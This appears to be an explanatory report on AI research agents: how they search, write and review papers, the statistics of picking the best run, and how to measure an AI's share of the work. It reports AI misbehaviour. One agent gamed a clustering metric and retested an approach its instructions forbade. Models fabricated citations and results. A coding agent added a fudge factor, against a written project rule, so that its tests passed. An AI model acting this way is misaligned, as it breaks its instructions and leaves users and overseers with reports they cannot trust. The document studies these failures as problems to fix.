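The AI Scientist-v2 came first, with an average improvement of 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the whole distance from the worst possible score to the best. Autoresearch came second with 0.192. It uses greedy search, which changes the current best program and keeps the change only if the score improves. The fixed-sequence version of The AI Scientist was near the bottom. AIRA was also near the bottom even though it uses tree search, as The AI Scientist-v2 does, so branching alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

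Greedy search did best on tasks where many small changes helped, and broader searches did better where few small changes helped. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when it stops making progress, and it beat all six other agents. They designed it after seeing the others' results, so its win is only preliminary support for their explanation.

Across the six agents, neither running time nor the amount of text processed predicted success. Yamada and colleagues found that their own system produced better papers, as scored by their automated reviewer, when they gave it more nodes. These findings are compatible because extra computing can help one system without making up for a poor strategy in another.

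### Why the best of 20 runs looks too good

Every search that tries many versions and keeps the best has a statistical problem. Suppose an agent builds 20 programs that classify a sensor as healthy or faulty. All 20 have a long-run accuracy of 90.0%, but the agent doesn't know this. Their scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so about two-thirds fall between 89.5% and 90.5%.

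If the variation follows the usual bell curve, the highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

90.0 + 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 90.9%

A paper that compares this winner with a 90.0% baseline will report a gain of 0.9 points that isn't real. The false gain grows with a longer search, and the best of 100 equally good classifiers would score about 91.3%.

After choosing the winner, the agent can expose the problem by freezing the winner's code and scoring it on a fresh test set that had no part in the choice. The winner's earlier luck doesn't affect this score, so the expected result is 90.0%. One fresh score can still be misleading, because it has about a 16% chance of being 90.5% or higher.

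Averaging repeated runs reduces this uncertainty. The average of ten new runs has a standard error of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16 points, so it will nearly always fall between 89.7% and 90.3%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90.9% would average well above that range. The agent has to leave out the original winning run, because averaging it with four new ones would give about 90.2%, preserving some of the false gain.

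Repeating the training with new seeds and the same test data can reveal a lucky training run, but not whether the test data happened to favor the winner. If the test weeks contain mostly broken compressors, and the winner happens to be good at those, it will do well in every repeat. Only testing on data from other weeks or other warehouses will reveal the weakness.

Sensor data also makes a test set look larger than it is. If 3,600 readings were independent, an accuracy of 90% would have a sampling error of 0.5 points. But 3,600 readings taken ten seconds apart cover only ten hours from a single sensor and are far from independent, so the real uncertainty could be several times greater.

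*AutoScientists* (2026) builds a check for noise into the search. The system accepts an improvement of more than two standard deviations immediately, reruns a smaller one with a second seed, and rejects anything that is no better. In the example, the threshold would be one point, so the system would rerun a typical winner at 90.9%. But it applies this rule to each candidate separately. If the current best is known to be 90.0% accurate, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of 20 equally good classifiers scores above 91.0% by luck and is accepted without a rerun.

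Agents do mistake random variation in scores for improvement. In one task in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), rerunning the same program changed the score by more than most changes to the program did. Agents claimed improvements several times more often than they achieved them, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a gain that wasn't real.

Test data also stops being an independent check once a system has used it to choose between runs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that Agent Laboratory, another system that writes papers, scored its candidate runs after the test results were available and tended to prefer those that did well on the test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) recommends reporting a score on unused data, with its standard error, next to the score that guided the selection. This takes little extra work and lets readers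 see how much of the gain remains on the unused data.

### Twelve weeks of agent-run experiments at Amazon

Benchmarks mostly use short experiments with a single clear score. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks for Amazon's book recommendations. The agents used the same greedy loop as Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy designed for five-minute experiments on one GPU.

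The first of two projects trained a program to suggest books that a customer might buy next. Each of its roughly 60 experiments took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The second project sorted books into a hierarchy of similar titles and ran more than 150 experiments, each taking 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. An experiment in the first project cost about 760 times as much as one in the second, yet four of the five classes of failure appeared in both.

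| Failure | Expensive project | Cheap project | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical faults, such as timeouts and full memory | 18% of experiments | 37% in the worst run | Check code before it runs, or undo the change afterwards |
| Repeating experiments that had already failed | About 5 cases | At least 6 cases | Keep findings in a file that later jobs read |
| Small changes with no real progress | 5 or more experiments in a row | 5 or more in a row | Have a critic agent or a person suggest a new direction |
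| Ignoring the cost of an experiment | Hours of GPU time lost per crash | 10 experiments wasted | Check expensive code before it runs |
| Pursuing the metric at the expense of its purpose | Not applicable | None of 15 runs met all three goals | Use several metrics and human checks (a partial remedy) |

Chandran and colleagues sum up their remedies as prevent, persist and redirect. For prevention, the expensive project used a second agent to rewrite each program before it ran. On its first use, this agent corrected 14 hidden bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight GPUs idle for over ten hours. An earlier version only described the bugs for the first agent to fix, and it broke down when it returned unreadable messages 14 times in a row. In the cheap project, checking every program in advance wasn't worth the effort, so the system reversed changes that failed.

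The instructions for the cheap project said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) didn't work and that the agent should not test it again. The agent tested it at least six times anyway, reasoning each time that the circumstances were different. This is a good reason to enforce budgets and permissions with ordinary software rather than relying on instructions to the agent.

A critic agent redirected the main agent when the best score had improved by less than 8% over five experiments. In one case, the critic told the main agent to stop adjusting the model and instead give the model better information about which books people buy together. The share of cases in which six suggestions included the customer's next purchase then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments.

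No remedy solved the problem with the metric. The sorting project scored groups by how similar their books were, and the agent found that it could raise the score by making ever smaller groups, many with a single book. People had to add a limit and further metrics. The agent never questioned whether the score measured anything useful, and Chandran and colleagues consider this an open problem.

The agents' best version of the suggestion program still scored 6.90%, 1.82 times the 3.79% that engineers had reached in four weeks of manual work. An agent also noticed, without being asked, that the engineers' version left out about 83% of the books because they had no purchase history, and it found a way to include them using their descriptions.

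Chandran and colleagues tested the same program on 11 dates, though, and 6.90% was the highest score. The average was 6.18%, which is 1.63 times the manual result. That is still a large gain, but about a fifth of the headline improvement came from choosing the best date. The additional agents also joined one after another during the campaign, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from running more experiments. All these scores are based on past purchases, and trials with real customers were still under way.

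### Checking the experiment or the manuscript

In *Scientist World*, where every result comes from running code, leading agents beat the published method 74% of the time. The agents had to improve a defined score, and on average half the measures in each task stayed hidden until the end. The versions they beat were reproductions by other agents, often at a reduced scale. This is still strong evidence that agents can do useful experimental work when someone has already chosen the question, the data and the metric.

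*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on a broader task: writing a full manuscript from a summary of a paper's hypotheses, experimental design, metrics and main findings. The summaries covered eight papers that had won awards at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 48 attempts, three produced nothing and eight produced manuscripts under three pages. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the remaining 37, five of them by Agent Laboratory and none by The AI Scientist-v2.

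Human experts then reviewed the ten accepted papers, with three reviewers for each, and were much harsher. Their average ratings ranged from borderline reject to reject, and 59% of their reviews flagged fabricated or unsupported claims. The overall ratings of the human and automated reviewers were only weakly correlated (0.29), though this figure is very uncertain with only ten papers.

Spending more didn't reliably produce better papers. CycleResearcher cost $0.46 per paper, Agent Laboratory $0.92 and AI Researcher $17.72, yet human reviewers preferred CycleResearcher's papers to AI Researcher's. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that design matters more than computing power, but the human reviewers saw only one paper by AI Researcher. The systems also ran on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

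Despite its name, *MLReplicate* doesn't test whether the systems reproduced the original results. Two of the eight source papers are position papers with no central experiment to repeat, and the reviewers judged the manuscripts without rerunning the code behind them. CycleResearcher, which had the lowest rate of flagged claims at 33%, only writes the text and runs no experiments.

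## How results become a formatted and checked paper

After the experiments, a research agent has to turn its experiment log into a paper. The April 2026 system formats its own publications, but nobody has published how. In documented systems, an ordinary program can check most of the formatting but not most of the argument. It can detect an empty cell in a table, for example, but not a conclusion that the table doesn't support.

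Suppose the cold-store log shows that the sensor with the prediction program detected 31 of 40 leaking door seals within an hour, while the plain sensor detected 24. The agent has to put these numbers in a table, explain how it got them, compare them with earlier work and decide what conclusions they support.

### From the experiment log to a draft

Most computer scientists write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system. The author types plain text with commands, such as one that inserts a figure, and a program compiles it into a PDF. Conferences and journals supply templates that set the layout. LaTeX suits agents because a language model can produce the whole paper as text.

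The first version of The AI Scientist fills in a blank conference template section by section, using the notes it kept during the experiments. It then searches for references in up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each one, which helps it cite the work for the right point. It compiles the paper and uses any error messages to correct the text, up to five times. Version 2 writes the full paper in one pass and then revises it. A model that can read images checks that each figure matches its caption.

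Older models often failed at this stage. In one set of runs by Yamada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 51 ideas into 37 finished papers, but GPT-4o produced only 16, partly because it struggled with LaTeX. Some papers that compiled had question marks in place of references, missing figures, the same figure in both the main text and the appendix, or the wrong number of pages.

Faults like these are easy to test for, because a program only has to check whether each reference in the text has an entry in the bibliography. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that caught 67 of 68 planted citations and cross-references that pointed to nothing, with no false alarms. Checking that a cited paper exists is much less reliable, as the reference checkers' many false alarms showed.

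### Spark-to-Paper

*Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system that covers the whole writing process. It consists of 13 "skills" for the coding assistant Claude Code. Each skill describes one task, the tools the assistant may use and the files it should produce. An orchestrator sets the order of the tasks, and the assistant decides how to do each one.

The system starts with a blueprint that sets out the research question, main claims, sections and experiments, and takes account of the venue's rules. It then builds a bibliography, drafts every section, removes repetition, reviews the draft, makes the figures and compiles the paper. It runs the experiments only after these steps, if it has the code and data. It must leave the cells of the results tables empty until there are results.

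This order helps keep the plan fixed, because the blueprint sets the data, baselines, metrics and table layouts before the system has any results. Human researchers sometimes publish their plans in advance for the same reason.

When the results arrive, the system accepts a number only if it can trace it to a dataset, settings, random seed, metric and output file. It must also be able to recalculate any average from the individual runs. A language model then labels each major claim. In the cold-store paper, the labels might work like this:

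| Label | Example | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The predicting sensor caught 31 of 40 leaks, and the plain sensor caught 24 | It stays |
| Partially supported | Predicting sensors catch more leaks (tested in only one warehouse) | The system narrows it or asks for more evidence |
| Unsupported | The method also works in freezers (no freezer data) | The system runs the missing experiment, or weakens or removes the claim |
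| Contradicted | Prediction reduces false alarms (the log shows more of them) | The system removes it or reports it as a limitation |
| Needs confirmation | Staff respond to alarms within ten minutes | The system asks the author |

The system changes the claim everywhere it appears and revises the abstract last. It draws plots directly from the stored results, so a language model never has to copy the values. For explanatory diagrams, it uses an image generator and then rebuilds the picture in code so that people can edit the text and shapes.

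Scripts called gates check the files between stages. A missing figure or a failed compilation stops the process, while a temporary fault in an online reference service only produces a warning. The scripts can't determine whether 31 leaks against 24 justifies a general claim about sensors, so the model decides and records its reasons for a person to inspect.

If the results still don't support the main idea after seven cycles of revising the experiments, the system must stop, write a failure report and start on a different idea. This is better than forcing a positive result, but if the next paper doesn't mention the failed attempts, readers face the same problem as when a paper reports only the best of 20 runs.

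Qian and colleagues tested the system on eight topics. A paper cost $8.10 and took 3.2 hours on average, compared with $0.66 and 16 minutes for a draft written in one pass. They matched 99.5% of the system's 384 references to real publications, compared with 97.8% in a sample of human preprints and 81% in the one-pass drafts. A match shows that a reference exists but doesn't show that it supports the text.

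In a second test, which came closer to assessing argument, Qian and colleagues planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material and counted how many each version of the system caught.

| Version | Planted claims caught (of 36) | Added cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass draft | 5 | – |
| With gates | 25 | $5.30 |
| With gates and self-review | 29 | $0.60 |
| With gates, self-review and adversarial review | 33 | $1.60 |

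The gates, which in this test included some checks by a model, made the most difference. Self-review compares each edit with the surrounding text, while adversarial review uses separate passes to challenge the whole paper. Each caught only four more claims, so chance could explain much of the gain. Planted claims may also be easier to spot than those a model produces unprompted.

Human raters considered 42 of the 57 complaints (74%) from the adversarial review valid. An agent that acted on every complaint would make a needless or harmful change about a quarter of the time.

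### Paper Pilot

Spark-to-Paper leaves the decision about evidence to a model, whereas *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) gives it to the paper's human owner. An AI reviewer can only advise, and the owner must approve the scope, literature, methods, evidence, claims, response to the AI reviewer, each section and the final version.

Each claim has a record of its exact wording, where it appears, the evidence for it, who approved it and how it has changed. The evidence might be a DOI, a results file or the number of an experimental run. The record also classifies the claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. "The predicting sensor caught 31 of 40 leaks" would be a grounded fact linked to a results file. "The method would reduce food waste" would be an inference at best, and a later edit could not reclassify it as a grounded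 fact without a new check.

For now, Paper Pilot is a set of instructions for a chatbot, and it relies on the owner to follow the procedure. Jha and colleagues tested a short version of the writing rules but not the human approvals, which are the main feature of the design. In each test, they gave two OpenAI models the same task with and without the rules, then scored the output with programs that counted or looked things up.

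In the main test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini had to write a literature review on six topics using four real papers, which covered only four of the topics. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 fabricated 25.2% of its citations. GPT-4o mini fabricated none, but wrote about the two uncovered topics without citing anything. With the rules, neither model fabricated a citation, and they marked the lack of sources in 88 of 90 cases.

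In a smaller test, the models were asked for results that weren't in the data, such as a measure of statistical significance. Without the rules, GPT-5.2 invented a number for 73% of the missing results and GPT-4o mini for all of them. The rules cut these rates to zero for GPT-5.2 and 27% for GPT-4o mini.

Revision was harder to control. The models were asked to make a careful paragraph "more polished and compelling". Without the rules, all 45 revisions made the claims stronger than the evidence supported. With the rules, 28 of 45 still did, mainly by removing cautious wording. The scoring program counted words, so some of these changes may have been harmless. This test and the one on missing results both used small, made-up datasets.

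The rules could also fail when a user insisted that the editor wouldn't accept placeholders. GPT-4o mini then broke the rules on 72% of the unsupported topics and GPT-5.2 on 8%. Software that blocks any claim that lacks a valid record would be safer than an instruction, as it was for budgets and permissions in experiments.

### How a reviewer agent works

The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer is one of the best-documented reviewer agents. It runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and receives the text of the finished paper and NeurIPS's guidelines for human reviewers. It fills in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and ethical concerns. It also scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Finally, it rates its own confidence and recommends acceptance or rejection.

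The model reviews the paper this way five times, with identical instructions. It then takes the role of area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and combines the five into one review and a final decision. In a small trial, using five reviews raised its balanced accuracy (defined below) from 72% to 77%. But the margin of error was about 11 points and using three reviews scored only 66%, so the benefit of combining reviews is uncertain.

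The reviewer doesn't search the literature or see the code or experiment log, so it has little chance of finding mismatches between the paper and its code. *Dude* (2026) tested systems with access to the code on 20 recent papers with 55 known mismatches. A single model found 53% of them. A multi-agent system found 82%, and 94% of its reports were correct.

To test the Automated Reviewer, Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Such conferences reject most submissions, so a program that always says "reject" can look fairly accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight:

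balanced accuracy = (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects) ÷ 2

Always rejecting scores 0% on accepted papers and 100% on rejected ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The human comparison comes from NeurIPS 2021, which sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers the first accepted (48.1%) and rejected 462 of the 558 the first rejected (82.8%). The average of these two rates is about 65%. Yamada and colleagues report 66%.

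| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because the model can't have seen the decisions in training. On those papers, the Automated Reviewer matches the human score but makes nearly opposite errors. It accepts half of the bad papers, while the human committee rejects half of the good ones. Its rate of wrongful acceptance is about three times the human rate, although Yamada and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

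This is a serious weakness in a system that can produce many papers. If it writes 100 papers and 10 deserve acceptance, a human committee would accept about 5 of the good papers and 15 of the other 90, at the rates in the table. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the others.

The leniency depends partly on the instructions. When Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject papers if it was unsure, wrongful acceptances fell from 45% to 18% and wrongful rejections rose from 15% to 41%, close to the human pattern. The comparison with people is inexact because the two sets of papers came from different conferences. All these figures measure agreement with a committee's decision, so if both committees miss a broken proof, a reviewer that also misses it counts as correct.

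After the review, the system revises the paper. In Spark-to-Paper, each complaint must quote the passage it concerns. The system then checks whether the problem is real, whether another part of the paper already deals with it and whether it falls outside the paper's scope. Complaints that pass these checks go back to the revision stage, and the loop ends when a new round finds nothing more.

A revision loop can also make a paper worse. According to *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), asking a model to anticipate criticism can change a paper's claims, and an AI reviewer may prefer the altered version. An agent could raise its score by replacing "caught 31 of 40 leaks" with "may help to detect some leaks", which is harder to criticise but gives the reader less information. The system should recheck the claims against the log after every revision.

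### When the writer and reviewer use the same model

If the writing agent assumes that a silent sensor means a normal temperature, a reviewer agent based on the same model may assume this too, because both have the same training and the same gaps in their knowledge. A fresh conversation hides the writer's earlier reasoning from the reviewer but doesn't change the model.

Repeating the review helps only with errors that the model misses at random. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of detecting any given error each time it reviews a paper. Three independent reviews would catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94% of the errors. But if the model always detects the same 60%, three reviews will still catch only 60%.

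*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found something close to the second case. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and rerunning the same models three times found nothing extra. Pooling reviews from different companies' models caught 91, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. An earlier test, described below, found more randomness: OpenAI's o3 caught 18.4% of errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four. Repeated reviews can therefore help, but using a different model is a better way to deal with shared errors.

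A model might also favour its own writing. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites evidence that language models rate text they wrote more highly. But in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the reviewer's strictness mattered more. Three agents reviewed 117 AI-written papers. Codex gave every agent's papers the lowest scores and Kimi Code gave them the highest, with an average gap of 2.8 points between the two. Kimi Code didn't rate its own papers above the others', so a lenient reviewer could approve a weak paper without favouring its own work.

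The AI Scientist reduces the risk of shared errors by using models from different companies. In version 2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the experiment code and OpenAI's o4-mini reviews the paper. But all five reviews come from o4-mini, so they are likely to share its consistent mistakes.

### Is reviewing harder than coding?

The AIRI–ITMO laboratory thinks reviewing research is harder for agents than writing code. According to ITMO, agents can already write code for experiments and produce quick prototypes, but reviewing also requires them to assess the logic of the research, the approach and the conclusions. This is plausible because a bad argument doesn't give the agent an error message to work from, as code does when it crashes.

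No test compares the two skills on a common scale, but several measure how many errors AI reviewers find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers from ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors that their authors had confirmed, 32 of which led to retractions. To score, a model must locate an error and describe it correctly.

The original results supported the laboratory's view. The best of ten models, o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported were on the list, so a person would have had to check about 15 other reports for each listed error. Some of those reports might have described real errors that nobody had recorded, though Son and colleagues consider this highly unlikely.

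Later results are much better:

| Test | Errors | Best single model | Best larger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, all errors (2025) | 91 real | 21.1% | – |
| SPOT, mathematics and computer science only (2026) | 29 real | 55.2% | 89.7% |
| Astrophysics papers (2026) | 177 planted | 61.3% | 70.6% |
| Machine-learning papers (2026) | 180 planted | 81.1% | 76.7% |
| Psychology papers (2026) | 100 planted | 71% | 93% (all reviews pooled) |

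*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer SPOT result. The tool divides a paper into parts, spends more computing time on the difficult ones and combines the reports. It uses web search to remove made-up theorems and papers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 26 of 29 errors in equations and proofs.

The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% on SPOT overstates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues used a more flexible grader and left out duplicated images, a type of error that o3 never found. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors within four attempts in 2025. Jayaram and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms.

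Google offered the tool to people submitting to ICML and to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Of 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said it had found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix, and 31% said they ran new experiments because of its feedback. But only 65% considered its comments mostly or entirely factual. Those who replied may also have been more satisfied than those who didn't.

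The astrophysics and machine-learning results come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which also found false-alarm rates below 10% for most systems. The choice of model mattered most. When told only to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With detailed instructions, Gemini found 37.3%, while GPT-5.5's result barely changed.

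Tools helped where they gave the model something it lacked. Claude Code, which could run its own calculations, caught 91.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, caught 46.7% of the misused citations in those papers because it had to open the cited work, while no other system caught more than 26.7% of them.

The claim that reviewing is too hard for current models is therefore out of date for errors that a reviewer can locate in a particular equation, number or citation. But Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately tested only these errors, leaving out novelty and importance. The laboratory argued mainly about the logic of the research, where the evidence better supports its view.

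*ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer caught 27% of the errors, and the one from The AI Scientist-v2 caught 21%. Common failures included overlooking inconsistent numbers and confusing cause with effect. Sometimes a reviewer recorded the error in its notes but left it out of the review. These reviewers used weaker models than GPT-5.5, so the best models may score higher.

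Even strong models have difficulty noticing missing information. Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and he had made all seven by deleting something from the paper. One deletion was the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer flagged its absence. The dead sensor battery is a similar problem because the paper never mentions batteries failing.

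A reviewer also has to decide which faults matter. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that many criticisms from newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, concern material deep in the appendix. These criticisms can be correct but have little bearing on the paper's main claim. An agent that treats all criticisms as equally important could revise minor details and leave the main argument weak.

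## The Internet of Things paper and the 90% figure

The title, data, results and venue of the April 2026 system's Internet of Things paper are unconfirmed, as is how the developers calculated that the system did 90% of the work.

Oseledets told Sklyuev in an interview that the system begins work after someone has set it a task. He thinks science still needs people, at least to propose hypotheses, look for patterns and understand the results. He was talking about research in general, but if the same split applied to this paper, the remaining 10% included deciding what to study and what the results meant. Agents can already do some of what he listed, since Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses.

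### Four ways to measure the work

Work on a paper has no standard unit, so the agent's share depends on what the developers count. Suppose a team without AI would need 200 hours for the cold-store study, from the first idea to the finished paper. With an agent, the team spends 20:

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours people still spend |
|---|---|---|
| Question and hypothesis | 10 | 8 |
| Literature | 40 | 2 |
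| Experimental design | 15 | 4 |
| Code and experiments | 80 | 1 |
| Interpretation and conclusions | 15 | 4 |
| Writing and formatting | 40 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 20 |

Measured in hours, the agent did 90% of the work. But people spent 16 of their 20 hours on the research question, the study design and the conclusions. They chose to study slow leaks instead of sudden breakdowns, insisted on comparing sensors that send the same number of messages, and decided that one warehouse was not enough to support a claim about all cold stores.

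Other measures of the same invented project give different shares:

| What the team counts | Total | Done by people | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of the original work | 200 | 20 | 90% |
| Steps in the project's records | 1,000 | 30 | 97% |
| Words in the paper | 6,000 | 300 | 95% |
| Main choices about the question, design and conclusions | 12 | 9 | 25% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. The share of choices is the best indication of who directed the research, but it is the hardest to measure. An agent makes thousands of small choices as it writes code, and counting them all would bring its share close to 100%. Somebody has to decide which 12 mattered, and two people could easily choose different ones.

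Even a share measured in hours can be calculated in more than one way. The 90% in the example compares the hours people spent with the hours they would have needed without AI, which can only be estimated unless somebody does the study both ways. A team could instead add up the hours that people and agents worked. If people worked for 20 hours and the agent ran for 180, the agent's share would again be 90%. If a faster agent did the same job in 20 hours, its share would drop to 50%.

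### How much time the system could save

If the 90% does refer to hours of the original work, it limits how much time the system can save. Let T be the hours a project takes without AI and h the share of that work that people keep. Let c be the time they spend checking the agent's work, also as a share of T. If the agent's own running time is negligible, the project now takes hT + cT hours:

speed-up = T ÷ (hT + cT) = 1/(h + c)

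With h = 0.10 and no checking, the speed-up is 10, and the 200-hour project takes 20 hours. If checking takes another 30 hours, c is 0.15, the project takes 50 hours and the speed-up falls to 4. Computer scientists use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

At this point, faster checking helps more than further automation. Halving the checking, from 0.15 to 0.075, raises the speed-up from 4 to 5.7, while halving the work that people still do themselves, from 0.10 to 0.05, raises it to 5.

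Failed attempts reduce the gain. If a team needs n drafts to get one worth publishing, and each takes the same effort, the speed-up is 1/(n(h + c)). With h = 0.10 and c = 0.15, four drafts take the full 200 hours and the team saves nothing. This assumes the team would have succeeded on its first attempt without AI, which favours the human side of the comparison. Still, a 90% figure for one successful paper could leave out a lot of human work on unsuccessful ones.

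The saving could also be small if the 90% refers to text. Writing and formatting take 40 of the 200 hours in the example. An agent that did 90% of that work and nothing else would save 36 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times (200/164).

Oseledets describes a possible future in which research groups pursue several topics at once and use AI to do as much as a whole institute used to. AIRI has 36 groups. For one group to do the work of 36 similar ones, people's own work and checking (h + c) could take only 1/36, or 2.8%, of the original time. A system that leaves people 10% of the work falls well short of this, even with no checking.

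### Ten interventions or a thousand

Some developers count human interventions instead of hours. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of 23 specialised agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly in machine learning theory. The paper defines a "steer" as a deliberate intervention that changes a run's direction, constraints or scope.

In the team's experience, turning a strong idea into a solid paper with leading AI tools often takes about 1,000 prompts, if it is possible at all. They want to reduce this to ten prompts and cut the researcher's instructions from about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) to about a thousand.

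Meeting both goals would mean 99% fewer interventions and 99.9% less text. These are targets, and Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that a proper evaluation would need to log the steers over repeated runs. Ten steers would not mean that the system had done 99% of the research, because a person supplies the hypothesis before the count begins and a single steer can change the whole project. The researcher may also have to read for hours before deciding how to steer.

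The agents do some of the planning. Three of them debate the research plan. One argues for questions that matter in practice, one for rigorous and new mathematics, and one for a compelling story. The literature agent starts by assuming that the main claim is already known and looks for evidence of this. If it finds any, the system must change the claim or explain why the earlier result doesn't cover it. The instructions encourage the system to stop and ask for direction when more rounds of work seem unlikely to add much.

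Abdelmoneum and colleagues found it surprisingly easy to automate the organisational side of research, including dividing a question into tasks, proofreading and recording the evidence for each claim. They leave people responsible for novelty, correctness, accurate citation and the decision to publish. They say this is because research lacks a reliable automatic score. Autoresearch gets a score after every five-minute run, but no score shows whether a theorem is important, which may take years to become clear.

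The software can therefore guarantee that a run produces every required file, but not that the claims in those files are true. Its internal reviewer gives at most 4 points to a draft with any of five serious faults, such as missing results or claims without evidence.

A run costs $2–10 for a light draft and $200–600 in the most expensive mode, which takes 4 to 10 hours. If the team sat idle during a 10-hour run on a 200-hour project, the speed-up would fall from 4 times to about 3.3 times, so ignoring the agent's running time makes only a modest difference here.

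### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

The agent's time matters much more when it gets stuck. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) recorded 12 working days of supervising Claude Code. The agent wrote about 2,100 lines of code to predict how galaxies cluster, and checked its results against those of an established program.

Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone, mostly errors in copying formulas and conventions from the older program. Nguyen sped up work on two more by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size, and the last three required a physicist's judgment. But the agent also spent 33 of its 57 sessions trying to fix a design that could not work.

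The design assumed that a smoothing effect in the galaxy pattern was the same in every direction. But galaxies move, so in the data the code was meant to predict, the effect depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight. Six of the code's nine predictions were wrong by 8% to 86%, and each adjustment that improved one made another worse. Nguyen suggested that the design itself might be wrong and asked the agent to reconsider, but the agent defended it and kept adjusting numbers.

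The agent changed its approach only when Nguyen named the missing piece of physics. It then rebuilt the code in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%. Lack of information was probably not the main problem, because the agent had found the relevant part of the older program in its first sessions. It had chosen a simpler part to copy and never reconsidered that choice.

Two predictions were still slightly off after the redesign. The agent added a multiplier to one formula, tried different values and found that 0.27 made every test pass. The project had a written rule against such fudge factors, but the agent treated the multiplier as an ordinary part of the formula. Nguyen asked what 0.27 corresponded to in the theory. It had no theoretical basis and only suited the one set of conditions used in the tests. The proper correction took three lines of code.

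An agent in the cold-store study could make the same mistake by multiplying every predicted temperature by 1.03 because this gave the best results in the test weeks. The program would pass its tests but fail in the next warehouse. Someone who looked only at the scores would not notice the problem, so checking has to include how the agent got them.

Checking can also save time. Nguyen estimates that a rule to call in a person after five to ten sessions without progress would have ended the deadlock at about session 30 instead of session 56. That would have saved nearly half of all the sessions in exchange for a little more of the physicist's time (a slightly larger c in the formula).

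The case involves one project and one supervisor, who also classified the problems, partly from memory. Nguyen accepts that the total could reasonably be 13 or 14 instead of 15. The detailed list has a separate entry for the agent's introduction of the 0.27 multiplier and labels it "autonomous", although this created a problem instead of solving one. A percentage based on this list depends heavily on how its author divides up events. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so it is impossible to tell from the record how often a supervisor's advice would have made things worse. The work dates from April 2026, and newer models may be better at questioning their own designs.

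### Large and small contributions

Two other cases show that a contribution's size can differ greatly from its importance. *Position* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Pro planned a paper in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, then drafted it and expanded the proofs over eight rounds of prompts. But the theorem came from a human expert who had not had time to publish it. The expert also pointed out missing earlier work and corrected a false assumption in a lemma, a smaller result used in a larger proof. If contributions were measured by word count, Gemini could get credit for most of the paper, even though the expert supplied the result.

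By contrast, a word count would understate AI's contribution to a physics preprint that Anthropic (2026) discussed in a February research roundup, because a formula takes up little of a paper's text. Physicists identified the problem and the conditions to study, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified the resulting expressions and conjectured a general formula. Anthropic considers this contribution useful but less of a conceptual leap than knowing where to look. However, Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and finding a formula that experts had not found can be a major part of a discovery.

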